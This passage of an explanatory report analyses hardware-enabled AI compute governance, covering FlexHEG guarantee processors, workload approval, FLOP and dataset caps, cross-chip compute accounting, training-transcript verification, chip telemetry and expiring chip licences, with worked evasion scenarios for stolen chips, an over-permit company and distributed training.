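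A separate processor is useful because it would be easier to trust than the AI chip. AI chips are complicated and their designs are secret, so a suspicious government can't examine them properly. A guarantee processor could be small, simple and open source, and inspectors could compare randomly chosen examples with the published design. They would have less need to understand the AI chip's internals, because they could watch what went in and out. The disadvantage is that someone might divert AI chips from the supply chain before the factory enclosed them. Petrie and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to pair each AI chip cryptographically with one guarantee processor so that the chip is useless without it.

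The best position for the guarantee processor is a compromise, because a processor closer to the AI chip would have access to more of the work but would have to handle far more data. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB per second with its own memory, 900 GB per second with neighbouring chips and 128 GB per second with the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because companies other than the AI chip's manufacturer can make one. Amazon already fits its own cards to Nvidia's racks. A network card carries only the traffic that leaves the server. It can also read the AI chip's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

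The computing overhead looks tolerable in theory. Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that encrypting all the traffic between neighbouring H100s would use about 3 per cent of the chips' computing power, and encrypting the memory traffic about 11 per cent. The guarantee processor couldn't repeat all of an AI chip's calculations, so it would recheck random samples. For Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it would ideally be as powerful as one of the chip's 192 main computing units.

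### How to judge a workload

The enclosure and the interlock let the guarantee processor block workloads, but it also needs a way to determine which ones to block. Petrie and Aarne discuss four methods.

The simplest method, which follows Shavit's 2023 design, is to keep records for auditors. The hardware stores fingerprints of the chip's memory at random moments, and the developer later hands over the full memory contents with the code and data that explain how each state led to the next. Auditors would learn a lot of trade secrets, and checking could take skilled engineers a long time. The records could instead stay with the developer unless something went wrong, like an aircraft's black box. Either way, auditors could discover violations only after they happened.

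Automated scanning requires no changes to the developer's code. The guarantee processor would measure things like power use, memory use and the pattern of communication between chips, and a classifier would infer what kind of work was going on. The classifier would sometimes flag permitted work and sometimes miss forbidden work. A developer wrongly flagged might have to reveal confidential work to show that it was permitted, while an owner who didn't mind getting caught could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed. Keeping the classifier secret would deter owners who feared getting caught, but parties to an international agreement might insist on seeing it. Petrie and Aarne suggest rescanning old logs whenever the classifier improves, so that anyone who had evaded an earlier version would risk discovery later.

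A third option makes developers declare their computation as a compute graph, which lists the mathematical operations and data transfers and shows how each result feeds into the next. The developer can submit the whole graph in advance, so the guarantee processor can check it before anything runs. But many current models don't follow a fixed plan. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes to a few specialised parts of the network that depend on the token, and a standard advance declaration can't describe that routing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

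The alternative is to declare each operation as it happens and have the guarantee processor recheck samples. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would produce about 10 KB of records per second for each chip. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB per second, or 86 TB a day, so the guarantee processors would have to share the analysis. They still consider this the most valuable line of research, because it would be more private than an audit, harder to fool than a scan and less restrictive than a fixed set of tools. They estimate that the declaration language and its tools would take about 24 person-years, and checks on basic properties, such as the number of linked chips, would take 4. They allow at least 10 more to explore harder properties that regulators would probably care about more, such as whether a run uses reinforcement learning or whether the developer carried out evaluations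 properly.

The last method is to let developers reach the hardware only through an approved software framework, perhaps a modified version of PyTorch, the library that Meta and several other leading developers use to define their training runs. The framework could omit certain functions, or refuse to start until the developer had entered the model's size and structure. False alarms would be rare because developers would be unable to write many of the forbidden workloads. However, PyTorch's designers did not intend it as a security barrier, and Petrie and Aarne expect that adapting such a library could introduce vulnerabilities.

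### Confidential computing across many chips

A signed record of a training run is of little use unless it covers all the chips involved. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia's confidential computing worked only within a single server and didn't support Nvidia's Grace processors, which control many of its newer AI chips. By August, the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode for several Blackwell chips.

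Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, contains 72 Rubin AI chips and 36 Vera processors, which support confidential computing, unlike Grace, according to Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (2026). VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection between its processors, including NVLink, and is the first to extend confidential computing across all of them. Nvidia says the rack is now in full production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that cloud providers including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. Encrypted links between chips, which were only a hope in earlier proposals, are therefore becoming a commercial product, at least within a rack.

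A very large training run needs many racks. The 29,000 H100s in the worked example would fill about 400 racks of 72 chips each, although the run would need fewer racks with faster Rubin chips. Someone would have to combine the records from all the racks into one trustworthy account of the run, and nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated this at that scale.

Confidential computing can also hinder oversight. It hides a customer's work from the cloud provider, which would otherwise be well placed to notice a forbidden training run. The customer also decides whether to share the attestation. As of April 2025, Nvidia's version also blocked other companies' devices from reading the AI chip's memory directly, which a FlexHEG network card would need to do. Petrie and Aarne thought Nvidia might have to change this restriction anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers.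 So far, progress in confidential computing has mostly helped developers who want to prove something about their work.

### What the FlexHEG prototypes have shown

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues said that work was under way on an open-source proof of concept for FlexHEG hardware, made from off-the-shelf parts. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and didn't expect it to meet all their security requirements.

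The technical report of April 2025 mentions one existing prototype, which takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. Power readings are hard to fake without physical changes and can help identify the type of workload, but measuring power from outside does not control which instructions a chip executes. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published test results from a prototype with a working interlock.

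FlexHEG's supporters were still seeking money for the main development work when the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. The essay proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype and show that it works in realistic conditions, after which industry would take over. The case that FlexHEG is feasible therefore rests mainly on the fact that many of its components exist separately. That is some evidence, but it doesn't show that they would work together at the speed of a modern AI chip.

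### The same code can train different models

Even perfect hardware may be unable to tell a forbidden workload from a permitted one by its code. Most training programs load data, make predictions, measure the errors and adjust the model. The same program could train a small model or an enormous one with a few changed settings. A program that learns patterns in biological sequences could learn from harmless proteins or from dangerous viruses. Approving the code would not restrict the data or the scale, which determine much of what a regulator would worry about. Forbidden workloads are even harder to identify from a single chip, because each chip may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication, as Petrie and Aarne note.

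Rice's theorem (1953) also poses a theoretical obstacle, because it implies that no general procedure can always decide correctly how any given program will behave. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI training, which consists of fairly simple operations, and a record of operations already performed avoids the problem. The practical difficulty seems more serious, since whether a model is dangerous depends on what it has learned, and the program that trained it may show very little about that. The safety proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted chips to require would face the same difficulty, because someone would first have to define safety precisely enough to prove it.

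Code approval works better as a way to exempt known, harmless programs. Petrie and colleagues suggest lifting the limit on cluster size for workloads that a regulator has signed, such as running a model already known to be safe. A weather service could get a signature for its simulation program and then use as many chips as it liked. The approach suits software that changes slowly and does one job.

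One option for AI training is to approve runs by size. Petrie and colleagues would exempt small clusters from all other rules and set the size limit low enough that nobody could feasibly combine many exempt clusters for a dangerous run. The authority would then need to examine only large runs, and it could focus on their scale, which is easier to establish than their purpose. This approach requires counting the computation, which is a separate control. It could also miss a system made of several separately trained networks, because each would look like a small model. Petrie and colleagues concede this, but they expect such systems to perform worse and think regulators could adjust the limits to compensate.

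Required evaluations are a more ambitious response because they test the model rather than the code. When a training run reached a set amount of computation, the guarantee processor would halt it until an automated test had checked the model for dangerous capabilities. If the test found none, training would continue. Otherwise, the developer would have to run more tests or add safety and security measures before resuming. Chips that run finished models could also require a signed receipt showing that a large model had passed.

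The hardware could keep both the questions and the model private during such tests. The tester would supply encrypted questions, the developer would supply an encrypted model, and the processor would release only the result. IFP presents a voluntary version as a commercial benefit, since a developer could prove to customers, without giving them the model, that it had passed a test.

The value of a required evaluation would depend on the test. Developers who can read the questions in advance can train the model to pass, but if the questions are secret, developers must trust whoever wrote them. The test also has to be automatic, which rules out the slower kinds of expert examination. A developer could also modify the model after it had passed. To prevent that, Petrie and colleagues would let large models leave the training chips only in encrypted form, readable by other FlexHEG chips that enforce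 the same rules. This might work, but it would extend the controls from training to every later use of the model.

### Researchers who change their code every day

AI researchers revise their programs constantly, so requiring a new signature for every version would be close to unworkable. It would cause trouble even during a single training run. Meta's 54-day run on some 16,000 H100s was interrupted about every three hours. Many of the interruptions were hardware faults that presumably needed no new code, but when engineers did have to fix the program, they couldn't have left 16,000 chips idle for days while an official reviewed the fix.

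Approving a framework instead would require far fewer signatures, since researchers could write what they liked within it. The delays would fall on people who write lower-level code. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's version of the H100 with slower links to comply with export controls. It managed this partly by using less precise arithmetic and overlapping calculation with communication. An approved framework might not have supported those techniques until someone updated it. Petrie and Aarne also worry that developers might lose efficiency if the rules banned operations whose timing made them hard to check.

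One guess is that people might tolerate cost increases of 1 or 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. Nobody seems to have measured the actual burden of workload approval, and researchers' lost time could easily matter more than the price of the hardware.

Exempting small clusters would probably help most, because researchers could try out ideas freely and seek approval only for a few large, planned runs. But the exemption would depend on the limits on cluster size, so it would have the same weaknesses.

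According to Petrie and colleagues, the burden also depends on whether the chips enforce the rules automatically or the developer only has to prove compliance. Automatic enforcement requires a regulator to write a system that can judge any workload anyone might invent, whereas a developer who has to prove compliance can arrange its own work to make the proof easy. Requiring proof therefore looks more practical for fast-changing research, but it would not stop an owner who is indifferent to punishment.

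### The three test cases

Signed firmware would not prevent a training run on the stolen batch of 30,000 chips, because the chips would come with genuine firmware that the thief would have no reason to change. Attestation would not prevent it either, since the thief could decline to send any records. Workload approval would do more, because the chips would block any unsigned program. But if the approved programs included a general-purpose training program, the thief could use it with any data, unless the approval also specified the owner or the size of the run. If the approval rules did exclude the thief's run, the thief would have to defeat the protections on thousands of chips, but would have plenty of time to try.

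Approving the code would not by itself stop the company with 100,000 chips from exceeding its permitted total, because the company would run the same code before and after reaching that total. Attestation would be more useful here than against the thief, because a regulator could demand signed records for all 100,000 chips and send inspectors if any were missing. The permit could also require an evaluation at 10^26 FLOP, which would halt the run on the 29th day if the hardware could count the computation reliably.

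Each of the thirty sites could run an ordinary training program, possibly an approved one, and a check at one site would cover only that site's share of the work. FlexHEG's signed records could in principle show that data arriving from another site came from training, but only if every site had the hardware. An exemption for small clusters might mean the sites needed no approval. To prevent that, the regulator would have to set the exempt size well below 1,000 chips, and Rahman's simulations of dispersed training suggest that even much smaller groups could be combined into a very large run.

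## Limits on the computation and data in a training run

A cap on computation or data would directly restrict the scale of a training run, which approval of the code leaves open.

### The two caps

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo on the FlexHEG design, includes two caps in its list of possible rules, one on the total FLOP of a training run and one on the size of its dataset. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sketches how FlexHEG's second processor, called the guarantee processor, could enforce them. The processor would track the computation behind every intermediate result and block any operation that would take the run past its cap, including one that merged two earlier results. It could track the amount of data behind each result in the same way. Even without a cap, a developer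 could use these totals to prove that a model took less than a stated amount of computation while keeping the exact figure secret.

A standard estimate connects the two quantities:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. About two are used to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, lists it at 5.76 × 10^23. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation should include only the parameters that each token uses. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give an answer 18 times too high.

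The rule counts every token the model processes, including repeats, so a second pass through the same text doubles the computation but leaves the dataset the same size. The table applies two invented caps, 10^24 FLOP and 2 trillion distinct tokens, to four training runs.

| Parameters | Distinct tokens | Passes | FLOP | Cap exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 trillion | 1 | 6 × 10^23 | Neither |
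| 100 billion | 1 trillion | 4 | 2.4 × 10^24 | Computation |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 | 6 × 10^24 | Computation |
| 10 billion | 10 trillion | 1 | 6 × 10^23 | Data |

A dataset cap restricts large models only indirectly. A very large model learns poorly from too little text, and each further pass through the same text helps less, so the cap would make large models a bad investment but wouldn't prevent anyone from training them. The cap would apply more directly to small models trained on a lot of data, which need little computation to run and which a FLOP cap might miss. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a data limit that applies only to particular types of model. This could suit models of biological sequences, where a dangerous training run may need little computation, but the hardware would need a way to recognise the type of model.

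### What a meter could measure

Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power use. Engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari therefore thinks they could support early domestic rules for cooperative companies but would be the weakest choice against a hostile owner. He prefers an enclosed guarantee processor where the stakes are higher.

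Counting operations is the most direct approach, but counting clock cycles and converting them to operations is often easier. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Nvidia uses on its own large clusters. The method multiplies the share of cycles in which the chip's matrix circuits are active by the clock speed as a share of its maximum. If the circuits are active for 50 per cent of cycles and the clock is running at 80 per cent of its maximum, the chip is working at 40 per cent of its peak computing rate. For an H100 at 16-bit precision, that is the 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second used in the worked example.

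In controlled tests, the method came within 2 percentage points of the true figure after the researchers corrected for padding. Chips process matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill any gaps with zeros, which added 2 to 3 per cent to the work on average for large, well-aligned matrices. Across 608 real training jobs, the method's results had a correlation of 0.78 with the figures from the training software. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the software. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54 per cent of top speed, about twice the 26 per cent shown by the counters, because its formula didn't fit the model's unusual design. Current laws rely on developers' own figures, and the fact that these can be so wrong without any intent to deceive is a good argument for metering.

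A legal cap would need to define an operation more carefully than any current threshold does. The definition would have to cover whether padding counts and how to treat different number formats. An H100 can do twice as many operations per cycle at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so a meter that counted only active cycles would miss half of the 8-bit work.

Memory traffic helps show whether arithmetic or memory is limiting a system's speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends using it for secondary checks but not to trigger a pause, because it varies too much. Energy use is easy to measure from outside. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at the rate in the worked example, the chips alone would use about 49 GWh to perform 10^26 FLOP. But newer chips do more work per unit of energy, so the conversion from energy to FLOP needs constant revision, and a climate simulation can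 draw as much power as a training run. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published study of how often power readings would lead inspectors to mistake other work for training.

### Adding up a run across thousands of chips

Measuring one chip's computation, even perfectly, would give almost no information about the size of a training run. In a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 chips, each chip does only about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and it would do as much in 100 days of any other heavy work. Even after five years of continuous use, an H100 would have done about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below every legal threshold. A cap on each chip's total that was low enough to prevent a large training run would also stop ordinary work.

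The chips must therefore combine their counts, but simple addition can count the same work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's two-chip example, chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000. In a real cluster, where chips exchange results every few seconds, the error would grow without limit.

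Their solution is for each guarantee processor to keep a log with a separate entry for every chip that could have influenced its data.

1. At the start, each chip powers down for long enough to erase its memory. Its guarantee processor then creates a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero.
2. Whenever a chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches the whole log.
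3. The receiving processor adds any sources that are missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same source, it keeps the higher count.
4. The sum of all the entries is the most computation that could have contributed to the data on that chip.

In the example, chip B's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. When the log returns to chip A, A already has the entry for its own 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the right total. A log covering a million sources would take up about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange. A finished model leaves the cluster with a signed copy of the log, so that anyone who later combines it with another model can avoid counting the shared work twice.

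The method is designed to overestimate. If a chip finished one job and started another without a restart, the first job's total would carry over into the second. But the method could miss work whose results nobody uses. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts at producing synthetic reasoning, which developers now generate in large quantities and often throw away. Whether that work should count towards a model's total is partly a legal question.

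Data from outside the cluster is a harder problem, because it could contain the results of earlier computation that the log doesn't cover. Petrie and Aarne suggest two safeguards. An auditor could inspect the data and sign a statement that people produced it, or the hardware could accept only data that had existed for a set time. They calculate that, with a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, someone trying to reach 10^27 FLOP by restarting from earlier results would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter without these safeguards, as long as the log recorded them.

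The delay would considerably slow evasion, but also honest developers who want to train on last week's news or their users' latest conversations. These developers would have to rely on auditors, and auditing trillions of tokens by sampling sounds expensive. The scheme also depends on FlexHEG's unproven interlock.

A company might also need to prove that it has not carried out a large run. With compute accounting, it would produce signed receipts for everything its chips had done and show that the receipts accounted for the data centre's whole capacity. If the receipts for 100,000 chips over 100 days covered 2.5 × 10^26 of a possible 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the unaccounted-for 10^26 FLOP would be enough to train a reportable model. The method works only if inspectors know how many chips the company has.

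Inspectors could collect some of this evidence without new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident network taps that record random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips or servers. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the declared work to check whether it produced the recorded data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would collect such records in a way both sides could trust. The device would provide raw evidence of how a cluster had used its computing power, but it would not find undeclared chips. Taps would help verify a cap but couldn't enforce it, because they can't halt a run.

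### Checking which data went in

A cap on dataset size requires a reliable record of the data as well as a count. In FlexHEG, the receipts could include a digital fingerprint of each batch, which would let a developer later show an auditor exactly what data the model was trained on. The fingerprints would also reveal repeated passes over the same batch, since identical batches have identical fingerprints. A regulator would still have to define when two slightly different passages count as the same.

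Shavit's is the best-known method for checking a developer's account of a run. It compares the chips' random snapshots with the developer's training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings (including the seed for any random choices) and copies of the model saved at intervals. An inspector picks a few pairs of consecutive copies, repeats the training between them and checks that the result is close to what the developer recorded. This would take place on a cluster with no outside connection that both sides trust, so the inspector need not see the data.

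The check relies on a particular training history leading almost inevitably to a particular snapshot. It should be extremely hard to invent a different history that produces the same billions of numbers, especially if the developer had to commit to the data and settings before training began. But Shavit concedes that nobody has proved this, and that the existing tests are rules of thumb, some of which other researchers have defeated.

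Inspectors could check a random sample of an owner's chips. If a share r of the chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, the chance that none of s randomly chosen chips holds it is (1 − r)^s. With evidence on 1 per cent of the chips, checking 230 gives a 90 per cent chance of finding it. Larger runs leave evidence on more chips, so detecting them takes fewer checks. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need about 24,300 checks a year to detect a run the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP) within a month, but about 60 for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. He estimates that detecting runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 checks a year and about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. That estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100.

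The scheme does not cover small runs, including the fine-tuning of existing models, or chips sold without the necessary security features.

Later research has reduced the computation needed to check transcripts. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) reports checks that add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original run, although the auditor must be trusted with the data and the model. Checking remained difficult because different chips round numbers differently, so a repeated run drifts from the original. The developers of Open-1B removed this problem for their language model. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), anyone can repeat any step of its pretraining on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same numbers. However, the central matrix calculations ran several times slower than normal, which would be a serious drawback for a run that already takes months.

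*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method with a lower standard of proof but much less overhead. The software records a compact fingerprint of the model at every training step, links the records in a signed chain, and repeats randomly chosen steps to check them. An outsider with full access to the model and data can then check whether a particular text was in the training data. On a 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. However, the practical version assumes that developers can't forge or modify disguised software running on their own machines, which seems a weak basis for a treaty.

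Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid such assumptions, because they let someone prove mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, but they are still far too slow. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes up to a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters, and a model with 100 billion is 10,000 times as large.

### Readings from chips that nobody trusts

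All these methods need some trustworthy component. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) investigated what an outsider could learn if both the chip and the computer controlling it might send false information. In this design, the outsider sends the chip a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes. A chip that is busy with other work should take longer to answer.

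They tested four kinds of puzzle, each of which puts pressure on a different part of the chip.

- A search for a number that meets a random-looking condition, which many circuits can work on in parallel.
- A chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so that extra circuits can't shorten it.
- Large matrix multiplications, which use the same circuits as most AI work.
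- A memory test, in which the chip must keep a large block of random data in its fast memory and answer questions about it at unpredictable times. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer is slow.

The researchers ran language models of various sizes alongside the puzzles on two Nvidia chips, an older T4 and an H100. Larger models generally caused longer delays. On the T4, a model occupying 9 GB of memory slowed the parallel search more than one occupying 2 GB. The clearest result came from the memory test on the H100, which used a 60 GB block of data. A 72-billion-parameter model was large enough to force some of the data out of the chip's memory, and answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's ordinary memory.

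The three calculation puzzles used noticeable power and memory and slowed the language models. The memory test had little effect on speed or power, but it reserved most of the chip's memory, which an honest owner would want to use.

Monfared and colleagues present the delays as clues to what a chip is doing, not as proof. They set no formal thresholds and did not measure how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss real use. Their competing workloads were trained models answering requests, so the experiments show that a chip is busy but not that it is training. The delays also do not give a FLOP count. At present, the method looks more useful for checking claims that chips are idle than for enforcing a cap on computation.

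Reliable readings from a chip make it much easier to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on routine measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, from nine Nvidia chip models. It identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, without access to the model or data and without slowing the chip. The method works only if the owner can't falsify the readings, so it still depends on secure hardware.

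### Does computation track danger?

Even a perfect meter would be of little use if the number it measured stopped corresponding to what a model could do. Better algorithms are the most familiar reason to expect this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the relationship with a simple equation:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b is everything else, mainly the quality of the algorithms. As b rises, a model needs less computation to reach the same capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed halved every year. After five years, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would then permit models far more capable than those it was meant to prevent.

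Reusing existing models weakens a cap more abruptly. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to reach advanced capabilities below a training threshold, including fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one and expanding a smaller one. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this separates a model's performance from the training run that originally produced it. The small model's own training run may look harmless even though the model gains many of the capabilities produced by a larger run.

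Models can also use more computation after training, for example by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at a problem. According to *Beyond Training*, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one go might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough computation on each answer. Every legal threshold it examines is based on training computation, not on the computation used to run a model. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) discusses a hypothesis that the two kinds of computation multiply, so that halving one and doubling the other leaves performance unchanged. If so, a developer could offset a tenfold cut in training by using ten times as much computation on every answer. That would be expensive for a service with millions of users but might be affordable for someone who wanted only one dangerous answer.

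The 100-fold saving is an illustration, and the trade may not work at every scale or for every task. Still, these objections are stronger than the complaint that FLOP is an imprecise measure, because they imply that a fixed cap would become less useful each year even if nobody broke it.

### Moving the cap, and buying time

The usual reply is to revise the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that a panel of experts do this regularly, guided by broad capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less computation than any earlier model, the panel would lower the cap. The paper advises against replacing the cap with such tests, because they can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and it recommends a large safety margin while the tests remain imprecise. FlexHEG's rules can be updated, so the chips could adopt the new cap. Petrie and Aarne suggest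 that adjusting a number within an agreed range might need fewer approvals than rewriting the rules.

Lowering the cap would affect many more companies and universities, whose training runs would mostly be for harmless purposes. In the illustration above, the cap would fall from 10^26 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP in five years, reducing the hardware needed for a 100-day run at the cap from 29,000 H100s to about 900. Inspections would also become more expensive, since Shavit's method needs far more checks to find smaller runs.

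Whether a limit covers reuse and later computation depends partly on how the rule defines a run. If a model leaves a FlexHEG cluster with a signed log, the total in that log could count toward any later fine-tuning. The log could in principle also cover the computation used to produce an answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including computation after training in any measure of a model's potential. These measures would not help with powerful models that people had already downloaded, because those models have no log and run on chips without a guarantee processor.

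A more modest defence of the cap is that it only needs to cause a delay. The largest runs still tend to produce new capabilities first, and Shavit argues that society most needs time to adapt to those capabilities. Sytsma's August 2026 RAND report, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, examines what such a delay is worth. In his model, each actor compares the value of a dangerous capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, that cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, and the gap between the number who want it and the number the authorities are willing to allow keeps widening. Enforcement may eventually cost more than governments can sustain, even if nobody has relaxed the policy.

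Sytsma concludes that measures such as export controls give governments limited time, which they can extend by choosing enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. They should use the time to build defences at later stages, particularly around the other things someone needs to turn an AI capability into harm, which may stay scarce after the models become common. Sytsma's model is deliberately simplified and doesn't predict how long this time would last.

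Automatic metering might suit Sytsma's advice fairly well, since checking one more chip would cost little once the hardware was in place. But developing it could take up several years of the period it was meant to extend. A FLOP cap therefore seems much easier to justify as a temporary measure than as a permanent limit on what anyone can build.

### The three test cases

If the hardware withstood attack, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would stop a training run on stolen chips, but only after the thief had a model as large as the cap allows. It would not stop smaller runs, because it applies the same limit whether or not the chips are stolen. Transcripts and inspections would not help, since the thief would keep no records and admit no inspectors.

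This control best suits the case of the company with 100,000 chips and a permit for 10^26 FLOP. Once the combined log reached the permitted total, the guarantee processors would block further training. If the company labelled the remaining work as a new run, the log would still show that the run had started from the old model. Without automatic enforcement, the company would have to account for another 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP by the 100th day. Under Shavit's scheme, with a snapshot every ten days on average, nearly every chip would hold evidence of the extra training, so inspectors would need to examine only a few. A dataset cap would be less reliable because the company could keep training on the same data.

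Each of the thirty sites would perform only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 97 days, a third of the EU's threshold, so a separate meter at each site would show nothing unusual. If every site had FlexHEG hardware, the logs would be sent with the data and the combined total would reach 10^26 FLOP. Data from a site without the hardware would arrive with no log, so the guarantee processors would treat it as outside data and require an audit or a delay. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder such parallel runs. That now looks optimistic, because methods like the one behind Covenant-72B exchange results too rarely for a few seconds to matter much, and a much longer delay would also slow ordinary work.

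## Permissions that expire and chips that switch themselves off

An expiring permission keeps a chip working only for people whom an authority continues to approve, so it controls who may train. A cap on computation, by contrast, applies equally to anyone who has the chip, including someone who stole it.

### Why designers don't rely on an off signal

An instruction to switch off a distant chip works only if it arrives, and the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that the chips that matter most may be in unknown places, shielded and without an internet connection.

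Designers therefore use a deadman's switch, which halts the chip unless it keeps receiving new permissions. The name comes from the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. If an owner cuts the chip off from the authority, the next permission can't arrive and the chip stops. Petrie and colleagues call this the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

Making chips switch off when their permission expires has two drawbacks. If a network fault, clerical error or other failure keeps a new permission from arriving, the chip shuts down just as it would if the authority had withheld the permission deliberately. The authority also can't stop a chip before its current permission expires. If it issued a 30-day permission yesterday, the chip can run for another 29 days, whatever the authority has learned since.

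### Tokens and programs with an expiry date

Aguirre's 2022 post *Crypto-fed computation*, the earliest version of this idea in this literature, proposed locks inside AI chips that would need a steady stream of cryptographic keys. Without the keys, a chip would drop to a small fraction of its normal capability or stop working. The supplier would know how many keys went to each place, so the system would also monitor use.

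Tegmark and Omohundro describe a "crypto drip", in which a regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, and the project would distribute them among its chips, which need them to keep running. They compare this to dangerous bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, so that any that escape soon die. They suggest that the tokens could expire soon after issue, because an owner could otherwise save them up and keep running the chips for months after the supply stopped.

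Tegmark and Omohundro's other proposal, "mortal AI", puts the expiry date in the program. A chip with a secure clock would refuse to run an approved program after that date but could still run others. The chip must already reject unapproved code for this to work. They describe each idea in only a few sentences and give no design for the chip.

### One licence from request to expiry

Offline licensing is a more developed form of the same idea. O'Gara and colleagues, following the RAND design by Kulp and colleagues, divide it into three parts. The licence is a signed file that sets how much work a chip may do. The meter counts the work. When the allowance runs out, the throttling action may stop the chip completely or limit one function, such as memory transfers.

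"Offline" means that the chip can check the licence without a live connection to the authority. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a slow online process, in which the authority decides whether to sign a licence, and a fast local one, in which the chip measures its own use.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) describes a minimal version in detail. The licence states how many clock cycles a chip may run, along with that chip's identity number and a serial number, and the regulator signs it. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. Petrie chose cycles because all AI chips can count them and the count closely tracks running time. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last 8.2 days on Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, at its top speed of 1.41 billion cycles per second.

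A licence would go through these steps.

1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips, perhaps with details of their location and purpose.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each chip. The owner loads the licence into the chip's memory, and can ideally load several at once.
3. When the chip starts up, it first verifies its firmware and then looks for an unused licence. It checks that the identity number is its own, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure and that the signature is genuine.
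4. The chip permanently records the serial number, adds the cycles to its allowance and begins work.
5. The allowance falls with each cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no further computation.

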